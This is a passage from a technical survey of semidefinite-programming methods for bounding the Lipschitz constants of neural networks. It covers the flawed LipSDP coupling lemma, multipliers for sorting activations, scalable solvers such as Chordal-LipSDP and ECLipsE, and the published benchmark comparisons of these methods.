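They also reported that the bounds with full coupling almost coincide with what they call the naive lower bound, $\|W^\ell\cdots W^0\|$. This agreement doesn't show that the coupled program is accurate, because its bound can lie below the true Lipschitz constant. In the tanh counterexample, $W^1W^0=0$ and the smallest $\rho$ of the coupled program is also 0, but the function has slope 0.93.

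Fazlyab and colleagues do not say which variant they used to compare training methods, or to compare ReLU with leaky ReLU. Each comparison is sound only if it used diagonal multipliers.

Later work has mostly adopted the correction. For example, ul Abdeen and colleagues cite the counterexamples as their reason for keeping $T$ diagonal. Pauli, Havens and colleagues also state that the 2019 lemma is wrong. For a network with elementwise activations, a reader should reject any certificate from this family whose $T$ has non-zero off-diagonal entries. The diagonal of $T$ may still be a useful starting point for the recursion in the previous section, which computes a valid $\rho$ from scratch.

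### The same distinction in control theory

Control theorists had encountered this problem before. They call a function positive if $v^\top\varphi(v)\ge0$ for every $v$, and incrementally positive if $\Delta v^\top\Delta\varphi\ge0$ for every pair of inputs, where $\Delta v$ is the difference between the inputs and $\Delta\varphi$ is the difference between their outputs. A multiplier preserves positivity if the first inequality still holds after the multiplier is applied to $v$, and preserves incremental positivity if the second still holds after it is applied to $\Delta v$.

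In 1968 Zames and Falb found a class of multipliers that preserve the positivity of monotone functions with one input and one output. According to *Zames-Falb multipliers for MIMO nonlinearities* (Safonov and Kulkarni, 2000), Zames and Falb conjectured that the result might extend to incrementally positive functions with several inputs and outputs. *Incremental positivity nonpreservation by stability multipliers* (Kulkarni and Safonov, 2002) reports the limitation that matters here, which is that these multipliers need not preserve incremental positivity. *Stability multipliers for MIMO monotone nonlinearities* (2003) derived the largest class of convolution multipliers that preserve ordinary, rather than incremental, positivity for block-structured functions that are monotone or incrementally positive.

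The coupled matrices of LipSDP-Network are symmetric, with off-diagonal entries that are never positive and row sums that are never negative, so they are doubly hyperdominant. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, identify the constraints built from doubly hyperdominant matrices as a special case of Zames–Falb multipliers and prove that they hold for ReLU at a single input. They can fail for the difference between two inputs. In the second counterexample, $\Delta v^\top\Delta\varphi=1$, which is consistent with incremental positivity, but $\Delta v^\top T\,\Delta\varphi=-0.5$.

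### Activations that couple their neurons

Non-diagonal multipliers are valid when the activation function acts on several neurons together. GroupSort, for example, divides the neurons into groups of equal size and sorts the values in each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. The Householder activation for a unit vector $h$ leaves a group's vector $z$ unchanged if $h^\top z>0$ and otherwise reflects it to $(I-2hh^\top)z$. With $h=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, this is MaxMin.

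These functions have no elementwise slope bounds, so Pauli, Havens and colleagues use two other properties. Sorting never increases the distance between two vectors, and it preserves the sum of the entries. If $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, every group satisfies

$$\|\Delta v\|^2-\|\Delta\varphi\|^2\ge0,\qquad \mathbf 1^\top\Delta\varphi=\mathbf 1^\top\Delta v .$$

The inequality gets a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$. Squaring both sides of the equation gives $(\mathbf 1^\top\Delta v)^2-(\mathbf 1^\top\Delta\varphi)^2=0$, and its multiplier $\gamma$ may have either sign because the expression is always zero. Together they give the constraint

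$$\Delta v^\top T\,\Delta v-\Delta\varphi^\top T\,\Delta\varphi\ge0,\qquad T=\lambda I+\gamma\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\ \text{for each group}.$$

Multiplying the sum equation by $\mathbf 1^\top\Delta v$ and by $\mathbf 1^\top\Delta\varphi$ gives two further quadratic equalities. Pauli, Havens and colleagues include both in their theorem, but leaving them out did not change the bounds in their tests on ordinary feedforward networks. For residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, they could leave out either one without changing the bounds, but not both.

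With one hidden layer, the new LMI separates into two conditions:

$$W^{1\top}W^1\preceq T,\qquad W^{0\top}TW^0\preceq\rho I .$$

For MaxMin on its own, both weight matrices are the identity. Then $T=I$ and $\rho=1$ satisfy the conditions, which gives the correct Lipschitz constant of 1. A MaxMin layer has two multipliers per pair of neurons, so the total is the same as in LipSDP-Neuron.

The Householder constraint replaces $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ with $I-hh^\top$, since the reflection preserves everything orthogonal to $h$. (The lemma has the correct matrix, but the equalities displayed in its proof still contain $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$.) In coordinates rotated so that one axis lies along $h$, a Householder activation is the absolute value, with slope bounds $[-1,1]$, on that coordinate and the identity on the others. The constraints of the earlier sections therefore apply, since they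 allow a negative lower slope.

Rewriting MaxMin with ReLUs loses accuracy. The identity is

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad \min(x_1,x_2)=x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),$$

and the standard slope constraints then certify only $\rho=2$, or $L=\sqrt2$. The arguments of the two ReLUs are negatives of each other, so their slopes always add up to 1. The LMI allows both slopes to be 1, in which case both outputs change by $\Delta x_1$ and the gain is $\sqrt2$. With suitable biases added to the ReLUs, this really happens. Since the LMI ignores biases, it cannot certify less than $\sqrt2$ for the rewritten function.

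Pauli, Havens and colleagues compared the methods on MaxMin networks trained on MNIST with adversarial examples. The results for networks with 32 neurons per hidden layer are typical:

| Weight matrices | Largest sampled gradient | New constraints | MaxMin rewritten with ReLUs | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.64 | 38.55 | 40.28 | 42.46 |
| 5 | 106.35 | 224.53 | 388.0 | 298.41 |
| 8 | 113.34 | 401.03 | 1,078.5 | 780 |
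| 18 | 267.32 | 17,432 | not reported | 73,405 |

For the smallest of these networks, an exhaustive search over all sorting patterns gave a formal Lipschitz constant of 37.75, and the SDP bound with the new constraints is only 2% higher. On the deeper networks, the ReLU version gives a larger bound than the norm product, which uses MaxMin's Lipschitz constant of 1 at every layer. The bound from the new constraints is well below the norm product at every depth, but with 18 weight matrices it is 65 times the largest gradient found at 200,000 random inputs.

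The advantage over the ReLU version does not hold in every case. For one output score and input changes measured in the maximum norm, the ReLU version gave slightly smaller bounds on two networks with one hidden layer (870.8 against 885.89 with 64 neurons, and 1,033.1 against 1,058.8 with 128).

### What richer constraints can do for ReLU

Vahedi Noori and colleagues characterise all valid incremental quadratic constraints for layers of ReLUs. They write the two vectors of neuron inputs as $\bar v=D_1p$ and $\hat v=D_2q$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices of signs and $p$ and $q$ have no negative entries. Once the signs are fixed, ReLU is linear, with $\varphi(\bar v)=\frac12(I+D_1)p$ and likewise for $\hat v$. A proposed constraint then becomes a quadratic form in the entries of $p$ and $q$. The constraint is valid exactly when, for every choice of signs, the matrix of this form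 is copositive, meaning that the form is non-negative for all non-negative $p$ and $q$.

For $n$ neurons there are $4^n$ choices of signs, more than a million for ten neurons. Testing even one matrix for copositivity is co-NP-complete. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore require the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries, which is sufficient for copositivity. Any bound they obtain this way is still valid.

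The complete set uses no property of ReLU beyond its slope bounds. For any $\Delta v>0$ and any $s$ between 0 and 1, moving a neuron's input from $-(1-s)\Delta v$ to $s\,\Delta v$ changes the input by $\Delta v$ and the output by $s\,\Delta v$. Each neuron's input can be chosen independently, so a layer of ReLUs can produce exactly the differences that the slope bounds allow. Any incremental constraint that holds for ReLU therefore also holds for tanh and every other activation with slope bounds $[0,1]$.

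This differs from the single-input case, where Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that only ReLU and its flipped version $-\varphi(-v)$ satisfy all the quadratic constraints that ReLU does. Knowing that all neurons apply the same function helps at one input, but that information is lost when the constraints use only differences.

Additional incremental constraints can still help, because the S-procedure does not extract everything that the slope bounds imply. They can reduce the relaxation gap, but they cannot take the bound below the formal Lipschitz constant. Vahedi Noori and colleagues give an example with three inputs and hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron. Without biases, the network is

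$$f(x)=-\begin{bmatrix}0.7\\1.3\end{bmatrix}\varphi\bigl(1.12\,\varphi(v_1)-0.63\,\varphi(v_2)\bigr),\qquad\begin{aligned}v_1&=-0.575\,x_1+0.42\,x_2+0.05\,x_3,\\ v_2&=-0.73\,x_1+0.2\,x_2-1.02\,x_3.\end{aligned}$$

The norm product gives a Lipschitz bound of 2.53, diagonal multipliers give 1.2528, and the relaxed complete set gives 1.1817. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance over ten million random pairs of inputs is also 1.1817, so the last bound is exact to the digits shown.

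The formal Lipschitz constant can be found by hand here because only three neurons have slopes to choose. The largest gain is 1.1817, with all slopes equal to 1. Setting the first or second neuron's slope to 0 gives 1.1815 or 1.1804. The diagonal multipliers therefore have a relaxation gap of 1.06 in this network, where three slope patterns nearly tie for the maximum. The complete set of multipliers closes this gap but takes 3.6 seconds instead of 0.3, even with only three neurons.

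While studying such examples, Vahedi Noori and colleagues also found a valid way to couple pairs of neurons that avoids the copositivity conditions:

$$(\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)^2+2\,\Delta\varphi_i\,\Delta\varphi_j\ge0 .$$

If $\Delta v_i$ and $\Delta v_j$ have the same sign, so do the output changes, and both terms are non-negative. If the signs differ, the slope bounds give $\Delta\varphi_i\Delta\varphi_j\ge\Delta v_i\Delta v_j$, so the left-hand side is at least $\Delta v_i^2+\Delta v_j^2$. No weighted sum of the single-neuron constraints implies this inequality through the S-procedure, so it is not redundant in the LMI. It needs only one multiplier per pair, like the invalid coupling of 2019. But in the example above, adding it to the diagonal constraints left the bound at 1.2528.

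## Solving the program for large networks

LipSDP has one constraint on a square matrix with a row for each input and each hidden neuron. The size of this matrix makes the program slow for a few thousand neurons and impractical on an ordinary computer for tens of thousands. Some later methods break the constraint into smaller ones and still reach the LipSDP optimum. Others are much faster but give a somewhat larger bound.

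### Where the time goes

Most semidefinite solvers use an interior-point method, which approaches the optimum through a series of Newton steps. Each step requires the inverse of the constraint matrix and the solution of a linear system with one equation per unknown. The inverse is generally dense even though the matrix is block-tridiagonal. Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that an $A\times A$ constraint with $B$ unknowns takes on the order of $A^3+A^2B^2$ operations. For $\ell$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, with one multiplier per neuron, $A$ and $B$ are both about $\ell m$, so the computation grows as $\ell^4m^4$.

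Fazlyab and colleagues timed LipSDP in 2019 with the solver MOSEK on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory. With one multiplier per neuron, a network with a single hidden layer took 82 seconds for 1,500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000. Doubling the width multiplied the time by about nine, less than the estimated factor of 16. With one multiplier for the whole layer, 3,000 neurons still took 473 seconds, because the matrix is the same size.

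Memory is also a constraint. For 50,000 hidden neurons, the inverse and the matrix of the linear system each have at least 2.5 billion entries, which take at least 20 GB in double precision.

If the network has more inputs than first-layer neurons, replacing $W^0$ with the smaller square matrix $(W^0W^{0\top})^{1/2}$ shrinks the constraint matrix without changing the bound, because the input enters only through $W^0x$. For the MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, this reduces the constraint matrix from 1,284 × 1,284 to 600 × 600.

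### Splitting the network into pieces

The largest network in the LipSDP paper had 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, 50,000 in all. Fazlyab and colleagues split it into five-layer sub-networks, bounded the Lipschitz constant of each one separately and multiplied the bounds. Each program then involves about 500 neurons, and the programs can be solved in parallel. The reported times were 708 seconds with one multiplier per neuron and 216 seconds with one per layer.

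Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of a network's pieces gives a valid bound for the whole network, but every cut loses the same kind of information as multiplying layer norms. Only the length of the difference between two outputs carries over from one piece to the next, so the bound must cover the case where the worst output direction of one piece is also the worst input direction of the next.

Splitting a network can double the certified bound, as the two-neuron difference network with a second hidden layer shows. Its weights are $W^0=(1,1)^\top$, $W^1=(1,-1)$ and $W^2=1$, and the undivided LMI certifies $L=1$. Cutting the network after the first hidden layer gives two pieces, each with a bound of $\sqrt2$. The first piece reaches this bound when both neurons move together, and the second when they move in opposite directions. Multiplying the two bounds gives 2, the same as the norm product.

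### Smaller constraints with the same optimum

A better way to divide the program is to use the zeros in the matrix. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) represents the matrix as a graph, with one vertex per row and an edge wherever an entry can be non-zero. The graph is chordal, meaning that every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours in the cycle. A clique is a set of vertices that are all connected to one another. By a theorem about sparse matrices, a matrix with a chordal pattern is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, one for each maximal clique, with zeros outside that clique's rows and columns.

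With diagonal multipliers, each maximal clique consists of two neighbouring layers. For two hidden layers and slope bounds $[0,1]$, the single constraint becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho I&-W^{0\top}T_1\\-T_1W^0&2T_1-X_1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,\qquad\begin{bmatrix}X_1&-W^{1\top}T_2\\-T_2W^1&2T_2-W^{2\top}W^2\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

The new unknown $X_1$ is a symmetric matrix that divides the block $2T_1$ between the two constraints. In the difference network, the certificate for $L=1$ was the sum of squares $(u-p-q)^2+(p-q-r)^2$, where $u$ is the input difference, $p$ and $q$ belong to the first hidden layer and $r$ to the second. It is already in this form. The first square involves only the input and the first hidden layer, and the second only the two hidden layers. The corresponding matrix is

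$$X_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Xue and colleagues prove that their program, Chordal-LipSDP, has the same optimal value as LipSDP. The largest constraint in Chordal-LipSDP has one row for each neuron in two neighbouring layers, however deep the network is. But every interior layer of $m$ neurons adds $m(m+1)/2$ unknowns, or 5,050 for 100 neurons, so the method helps with depth rather than width.

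Xue and colleagues tested Chordal-LipSDP on 50 random networks with 5 to 50 layers of 10 to 50 neurons, using MOSEK on an Intel i9-9940X processor with 125 GB of memory. They give the times only as plots. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP on networks deeper than about 20 layers, but not necessarily on those with ten or fewer, where setting up many constraints probably takes more time than it saves. LipSDP almost always ran significantly faster when they solved its dual problem, so both forms are worth trying.

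Rescaling the weights has also been found to help the solver on larger problems. The original bound can be recovered afterward because multiplying one weight matrix by a constant multiplies the LMI bound by the same constant. One can therefore divide every matrix by its norm, solve the program and multiply the resulting bound by the product of the norms.

Chordal-LipSDP couples each neuron to the next $\tau$ neurons in the stacked vector. Raising $\tau$ lowered the reported bounds by at least a factor of ten. However, these couplings are the same as in LipSDP-Network, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that in general only $\tau=0$ gives a certificate.

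Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer used dynamic programming to derive their equivalent layer-by-layer LMIs, described earlier. A value function gives how much cost can still follow from a given state. Here the state is the difference $\Delta x^k$ at layer $k$, and the cost is the squared output change. The quadratic $(\Delta x^k)^\top X_k\,\Delta x^k$ bounds that cost from above, and each small constraint keeps the bound valid from one layer to the next. Each $X_k$ appears in two neighbouring constraints, so the solver has to solve all the constraints together, which preserves the LipSDP optimum. Splitting the network corresponds to the special case in which $X_k$ must be a multiple of the identity at each cut.

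Xu and Sivaranjani did not include the dynamic-programming form in their timings, so it is unclear how its speed on fully connected networks compares with that of the other methods.

### Replacing the constraint by an eigenvalue

Interior-point methods must store and factorise large matrices, whereas first-order methods need only derivatives. Wang, Hu and co-authors (2024) reformulated LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem that suits first-order methods. The reformulation is called EP-LipSDP, and its code is called LipDiff. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026), EP-LipSDP preserves the optimal bound and needs far less memory than an interior-point solver.

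A short calculation shows how an eigenvalue can replace the constraint. Take slope bounds $[0,1]$ and an input difference of length 1. The difference at hidden layer $k$ has squared length at most $\|W^0\|^2\cdots\|W^{k-1}\|^2$, so the squared length of the stacked difference $\Delta\mathbf x$ is at most

$$R=1+\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\|W^0\|^2\cdots\|W^{k-1}\|^2 .$$

The identity used to prove the LMI theorem was $\|\Delta f\|^2=\rho\|\Delta x\|^2+\Delta\mathbf x^\top M(\rho,T)\,\Delta\mathbf x-S$, where $S\ge0$ is the weighted sum of the neurons' constraints. Hence

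$$L^2\le\rho+R\,\max\bigl(0,\lambda_{\max}(M(\rho,T))\bigr)$$

for every $\rho\ge0$ and every diagonal $T$ with non-negative entries. If $\rho$ and $T$ satisfy the LMI, the second term is zero. If they do not, the second term is a penalty, and the right-hand side is still a valid bound. Minimising it gives the LipSDP optimum and nothing lower, because the limits on the lengths already follow from the neurons' constraints in the relaxed problem.

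Let $z$ be a unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is simple, its derivative with respect to a neuron's multiplier is that neuron's quadratic constraint evaluated at $z$. A gradient step therefore raises the multipliers of neurons whose constraints $z$ violates. Finding $z$ takes only repeated multiplications by the weight matrices.

In practice, the minimisation can stop far from the optimum. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipDiff on a random network with 20 layers of 80 neurons, it took 22 seconds on two NVIDIA A100 graphics processors and returned a bound 1.72 times the norm product. The bound was 156 times the norm product with 30 layers, and more than two million times with 50 layers of 40 neurons. The factor $R$ may be part of the reason, because for $R=10^4$ a leftover eigenvalue of 0.01 adds 100 to $\rho$.

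In the formulation above, if a run starts from the multipliers that give the norm product and keeps the best value it finds, its final bound is no worse than the norm product.

### Choosing one layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani take a different route in ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast. They choose the multipliers for the first hidden layer, fix them and continue to the next. Both algorithms use the elimination recursion described earlier. With

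$$F_k=W^{k-1}S_{k-1}^{-1}W^{(k-1)\top},\qquad S_k=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kF_k\Lambda_k,\qquad S_0=I,$$

the certified $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F_{\ell+1}$. By the same formula, the largest eigenvalue of $F_{k+1}$ is a certified $\rho$ for the shorter network that ends with the weight matrix $W^k$.

At layer $k$, ECLipsE minimises the certified bound of this shorter network over $\Lambda_k$, with all earlier multipliers fixed. The largest eigenvalue of $F_{k+1}$ is at most $1/c$ exactly when $S_k\succeq c\,W^{k\top}W^k$, so the algorithm maximises $c$. The condition is quadratic in $\Lambda_k$, but a Schur complement makes it linear:

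$$\begin{bmatrix}2\Lambda_k-c\,W^{k\top}W^k&\Lambda_kF_k^{1/2}\\F_k^{1/2}\Lambda_k&I\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

This constraint has twice as many rows as the layer has neurons, and the program's unknowns are $c$ and one variable per neuron. The total computation grows as $\ell m^4$, so it is linear in the depth $\ell$.

For one hidden layer, the shorter network is the whole network, so ECLipsE solves LipSDP exactly. With more layers it can lose something, because a choice that is good for the shorter network may be poor for the full one. Take

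$$W^0=\begin{bmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W^1=I,\qquad W^2=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The output depends only on the second channel, and LipSDP certifies $L=1$. But ECLipsE chooses $\Lambda_1$ without using $W^2$. The first channel alone limits $c$ to $1/100$, so the second channel's multiplier can be anything between about 0.005 and 1.995 without affecting $c$. The final bound lies between 1 and the norm product, 10, depending on which value the solver returns.

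Xu and Sivaranjani compared ECLipsE with LipSDP on random networks with 4 inputs, 1 output and 2 to 100 layers (counting weight matrices) of 20 to 100 neurons, using a 12-core laptop with 16 GB of memory. Wherever LipSDP finished within 15 minutes and the paper reports its bound, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% larger. For 20 layers of 100 neurons, both certified a bound of 0.276; ECLipsE took 36 seconds and LipSDP took 789. Random weights rarely produce a channel that later layers ignore, so the gap between the two bounds might be larger for trained networks with many unused neurons.

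ECLipsE is still slow for wide layers. Xu and Sivaranjani say its running time grows linearly with width, which roughly fits their timings up to 100 neurons per layer. But on networks with 50 layers, the time rose from 388 seconds at 150 neurons per layer to 1,387 seconds at 200, and at 300 the program did not finish within half an hour.

ECLipsE-Fast needs no semidefinite program at all. It uses one multiplier per layer, $\Lambda_k=\lambda I$, and ignores the next weight matrix. If $\sigma_k$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F_k$, the smallest eigenvalue of $S_k$ is $2\lambda-\lambda^2\sigma_k$. This is greatest at $\lambda=1/\sigma_k$, where it equals $1/\sigma_k$. The rule is therefore

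$$\Lambda_k=\frac1{\sigma_k}I .$$

Since $S_k\succeq I/\sigma_k$, the next eigenvalue satisfies $\sigma_{k+1}\le\|W^k\|^2\sigma_k$. Applying this inequality layer by layer shows that the ECLipsE-Fast bound never exceeds the norm product. In the difference network, the ECLipsE-Fast bound is $L=\sqrt2$, between the LipSDP bound of 1 and the norm product of 2.

The running time falls to the order of $\ell m^3$. For 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds on the laptop, but its bound was 0.912 times the norm product, only about 9% lower. On the random networks where Xu and Sivaranjani could run both methods, its bound was within about 1% of the bound from LipSDP-Layer, which also uses one multiplier per layer. ECLipsE-Fast's bound is therefore looser than LipSDP-Neuron's mostly because the neurons in each layer share a multiplier, and only slightly because the multipliers are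 chosen one layer at a time.

### Other closed-form choices

Syed and Hu ask which other multipliers one can write down without a solver. They start from the condition already used to repair a solver's multipliers,

$$\Lambda_k^{-1}\succ\tfrac12F_k ,$$

which means that any simple way to place a diagonal matrix above $\frac12F_k$ gives a valid bound. They propose four.

ECLipsE-SN uses $\Lambda_k=(c/\sigma_k)I$ with any $c$ between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-Fast sets $c=1$, which is not always the best choice. In the difference network, the best common value for both hidden layers is $c=4/3$, which lowers the bound from 1.414 to 1.299. For a network with one hidden layer, every admissible shared multiplier has this form, so searching over $c$ solves LipSDP-Layer.

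ECLipsE-GC gives every neuron its own multiplier. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, a symmetric matrix is positive definite if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This suggests

$$(\Lambda_k)_{ii}=\frac{c}{\sum_j|(F_k)_{ij}|},\qquad 0<c<2 .$$

On the network $(0.1\,\varphi(10x_1),\varphi(x_2))$ from the previous section, this rule with $c=1$ certifies the exact Lipschitz constant, 1, while ECLipsE-Fast gives 7.09 and LipSDP-Layer gives 5.05. The matrix $F_1$ is diagonal here, so Gershgorin's theorem gives its eigenvalues exactly. When $F_k$ has many large off-diagonal entries, the row sums can be much larger than the eigenvalues.

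ECLipsE-GCS applies the same rule after a diagonal rescaling of $F_k$. ECLipsE-Shift first takes out the diagonal part of $\frac12F_k$ and uses a largest singular value only for the remainder. If $D_k$ is that diagonal part, it sets

$$\Lambda_k^{-1}=D_k+c\,\|\tfrac12F_k-D_k\|\,I,\qquad c>1 .$$

None of these rules is best for every network. Syed and Hu tested them on four three-layer MNIST networks from Xu and Sivaranjani's published material, with 100 to 400 neurons per layer. ECLipsE-Shift gave the smallest bound on all four. With 100 neurons per layer, its bound was 17.32, compared with 18.79 for ECLipsE-Fast. With 400 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-GC gave a larger bound than ECLipsE-Fast, 21.38 compared with 19.92.

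On random networks with 20 to 100 layers, ECLipsE-GC gave tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE-GCS. For 100 layers of 100 neurons, the bounds were 67.64 for ECLipsE-GC, 74.57 for ECLipsE-Fast and 91.33 for ECLipsE-GCS. Syed and Hu's ECLipsE-Fast values match Xu and Sivaranjani's in every printed digit for the same network sizes, so the networks are almost certainly the same. If they are, the norm product for the 100-layer network is 95.26 and ECLipsE's bound is 57.73, so ECLipsE-GC closes about 40% of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE without a semidefinite solver.

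The best $c$ also varies. Syed and Hu used 1.3 for ECLipsE-SN on the MNIST networks, but the same value made the bounds worse on the deep random ones. They recommend computing all four bounds for several values of $c$ and keeping the smallest, which is valid because each bound holds on its own.

With $c=1$, ECLipsE-SN tolerates moderate errors in the computed eigenvalue. If power iteration stops early and underestimates $\sigma_k$, the multipliers are too large, but they remain admissible as long as the error is less than a factor of two. With $c=1.99$, there is almost no margin for error. In either case, the eigenvalue at the output needs a reliable upper bound.

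### The methods side by side

Only Xu and Sivaranjani ran several of these methods on the same networks. The table gives results for their random network with 20 layers of 80 neurons. Figures marked with an asterisk come from a different network or different hardware, so they are not comparable with the rest.

| Method | Keeps the LipSDP optimum | Network | Hardware | Time | Bound relative to LipSDP | Bound relative to norm product |
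|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron, undivided | yes | 20 layers of 80 | 12-core laptop | 303 s | 1 | 0.765 |
| LipSDP-Layer, undivided | no | 20 layers of 80 | 12-core laptop | 125 s | 1.15 | 0.878 |
| ECLipsE | no | 20 layers of 80 | 12-core laptop | 28 s | 1.0005 | 0.765 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | no | 20 layers of 80 | 12-core laptop | 0.05 s | 1.15 | 0.881 |
| EP-LipSDP (LipDiff) | in theory | 20 layers of 80 | two A100 processors* | 22 s* | 2.25 | 1.72 |
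| Chordal-LipSDP, $\tau=0$ | yes | up to 50 layers of 50* | i9-9940X, 125 GB* | plotted only* | 1 | plotted only* |
| Dynamic programming | yes | not in this comparison | – | – | 1 | – |
| ECLipsE-GC | no | 100 layers of 100* | not stated* | plotted only* | LipSDP not run | 0.71* |
| LipSDP-Neuron in pieces | no | 500 hidden layers of 100* | 9-core computer, 16 GB* | 708 s* | undivided LipSDP not run | not reported |

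Xu and Sivaranjani compared ECLipsE with a split version of LipSDP-Neuron on their wider networks. For 50 layers of 150 neurons and a splitting size of 5, split LipSDP-Neuron took 451 seconds and gave a bound of 0.758 times the norm product, while ECLipsE took 388 seconds and gave one of 0.744 times. For 200 neurons per layer, the times were nearly equal, and ECLipsE again gave the smaller bound.

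On these random networks, all of the methods improve most on the norm product when the network is deep and narrow. With 80 neurons per layer, ECLipsE's bound falls from 0.765 times the norm product at 20 layers to 0.557 at 100. With 50 layers, the ratio rises from 0.38 at 20 neurons per layer to 0.77 at 200.

The table leaves out one method from the published comparison, the older one by Combettes and Pesquet, which is called CPLip there and described as the most accurate on small networks. Its printed bounds cannot be right. CPLip treats the activation layer as a single averaged operator, which is the same constraint that LipSDP-Layer uses, and no bound based on that constraint can be below half the norm product. The printed bounds for one hidden layer are about 0.46 times the norm product. At every size, the printed bounds are half of the LipSDP-Layer bounds, apart from rounding and differences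 of a fraction of a percent (for example, 0.469 against 0.938), so the calculation probably dropped a factor of two.

Wang and colleagues review the same methods for networks inside feedback systems and rank them in much the same way. They describe EP-LipSDP as the tighter option, though it takes more computation, and ECLipsE as nearly as tight as LipSDP, with memory use that does not grow with depth. ECLipsE-Fast and Syed and Hu's variants take the least computation and usually give looser bounds.

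Their application also uses the multipliers, whereas a simpler stability test would use only $L$. One of the scalable methods chooses the multipliers for all layers but the last. A final LMI then combines the last layer with the surrounding system. The size of this LMI depends on the widths of the last two layers but not on the depth of the network. Spending extra time on a tighter method can give a smaller Lipschitz bound for the earlier layers, which also tends to make the final LMI easier to satisfy.

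Wang and colleagues also show how to use the scalable methods with weighted input distances. If the input distance is $\Delta x^\top P\,\Delta x$ with $P=C^\top C$ and $C$ invertible, one replaces $W^0$ with $W^0C^{-1}$ and runs the methods unchanged.

### The largest networks

In the experiments by Fazlyab, Xue, Xu and Sivaranjani, and Syed and Hu, undivided LipSDP was solved only for networks with up to about 3,000 hidden neurons. The largest network with an optimal per-neuron bound had a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons and was tested in 2019. Chordal-LipSDP gives the same kind of bound, and its largest test network had 2,450 hidden neurons in 49 hidden layers.

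The largest networks in the printed tables for ECLipsE have about 10,000 hidden neurons, arranged as 50 layers of 200 or 100 layers of 100. ECLipsE's bounds for these networks are probably close to the LipSDP optimum, but nobody could compute that optimum at this size to check.

Two networks had about 50,000 hidden neurons. For the 2019 network, which had 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound was a product of bounds for five-layer pieces. For the other, which had 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, the ECLipsE-Fast bound was only 9% below the norm product. Both networks were therefore certified with a weaker kind of bound than a LipSDP bound for the whole network.

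### Choosing a method

The closed-form bounds are a sensible start for a network of any size, since even the largest case took seconds. If the smallest of them is already low enough for the purpose, nothing more is needed. Otherwise the choice depends on width, depth and time, with thresholds that will shift with the computer:

- Up to about 1,000 hidden neurons, solve LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron. Ten layers of 100 neurons took a minute and a half. With a quarter of an hour to spare, 2,000 to 3,000 neurons are possible.
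- If the network has more than about 20 layers of at most 50 neurons and the exact LipSDP optimum matters, use the chordal form with $\tau=0$.
- For deeper networks with up to about 200 neurons per layer, use ECLipsE. It took three minutes for 100 layers of 100 neurons and 23 minutes for 50 layers of 200.
- For wider layers, keep the best closed-form bound. If a graphics processor and more time are available, EP-LipSDP can start from the closed-form multipliers and may lower the bound further, but there is little evidence yet on how much it gains on networks of this kind.

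## How far the bound overshoots, and why

A LipSDP bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant for two reasons. First, the LMI contains the weights and the slope bounds but no biases, so the Lipschitz bound must hold for every combination of neuron slopes, including combinations that no input produces. Second, the S-procedure does not always find the smallest such bound.

The formal Lipschitz constant separates the two effects. It is

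$$L_{\rm formal}=\max_{D_1,\dots,D_\ell}\bigl\|W^\ell D_\ell W^{\ell-1}\cdots D_1W^0\bigr\| ,$$

where each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with entries in $[\alpha,\beta]$. The name comes from Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*. For any two inputs, each neuron multiplies its input difference by some slope in $[\alpha,\beta]$, so $\Delta f$ equals one of these matrix products times $\Delta x$. For slope bounds $[0,1]$ this gives

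$$L\ \le\ L_{\rm formal}\ \le\ L_{\rm LipSDP}\ \le\ \text{norm product}.$$

The norm is a convex function of any single neuron's slope, so the maximum occurs with every slope at $\alpha$ or $\beta$. That leaves $2^n$ patterns to check for $n$ neurons. Wang and colleagues checked all patterns for 16 neurons in about five seconds, but doing so for 64 neurons is infeasible.

### What the S-procedure loses

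Write $u$ for the input difference, and $v_i$ and $w_i$ for the differences at the input and output of neuron $i$. The square of the formal Lipschitz constant is the optimal value of a quadratic problem:

$$\text{maximise }\|\Delta f\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|u\|^2\le1,\quad(w_i-\alpha v_i)(\beta v_i-w_i)\ge0\ \text{ for every neuron } i .$$

The constraint on neuron $i$ says exactly that $w_i$ is $v_i$ times a slope in $[\alpha,\beta]$. The problem is not convex, and the standard way to bound it from above is Lagrangian relaxation. One adds every constraint to the objective with a non-negative weight, here $\rho$ for the first and $2t_i$ for neuron $i$:

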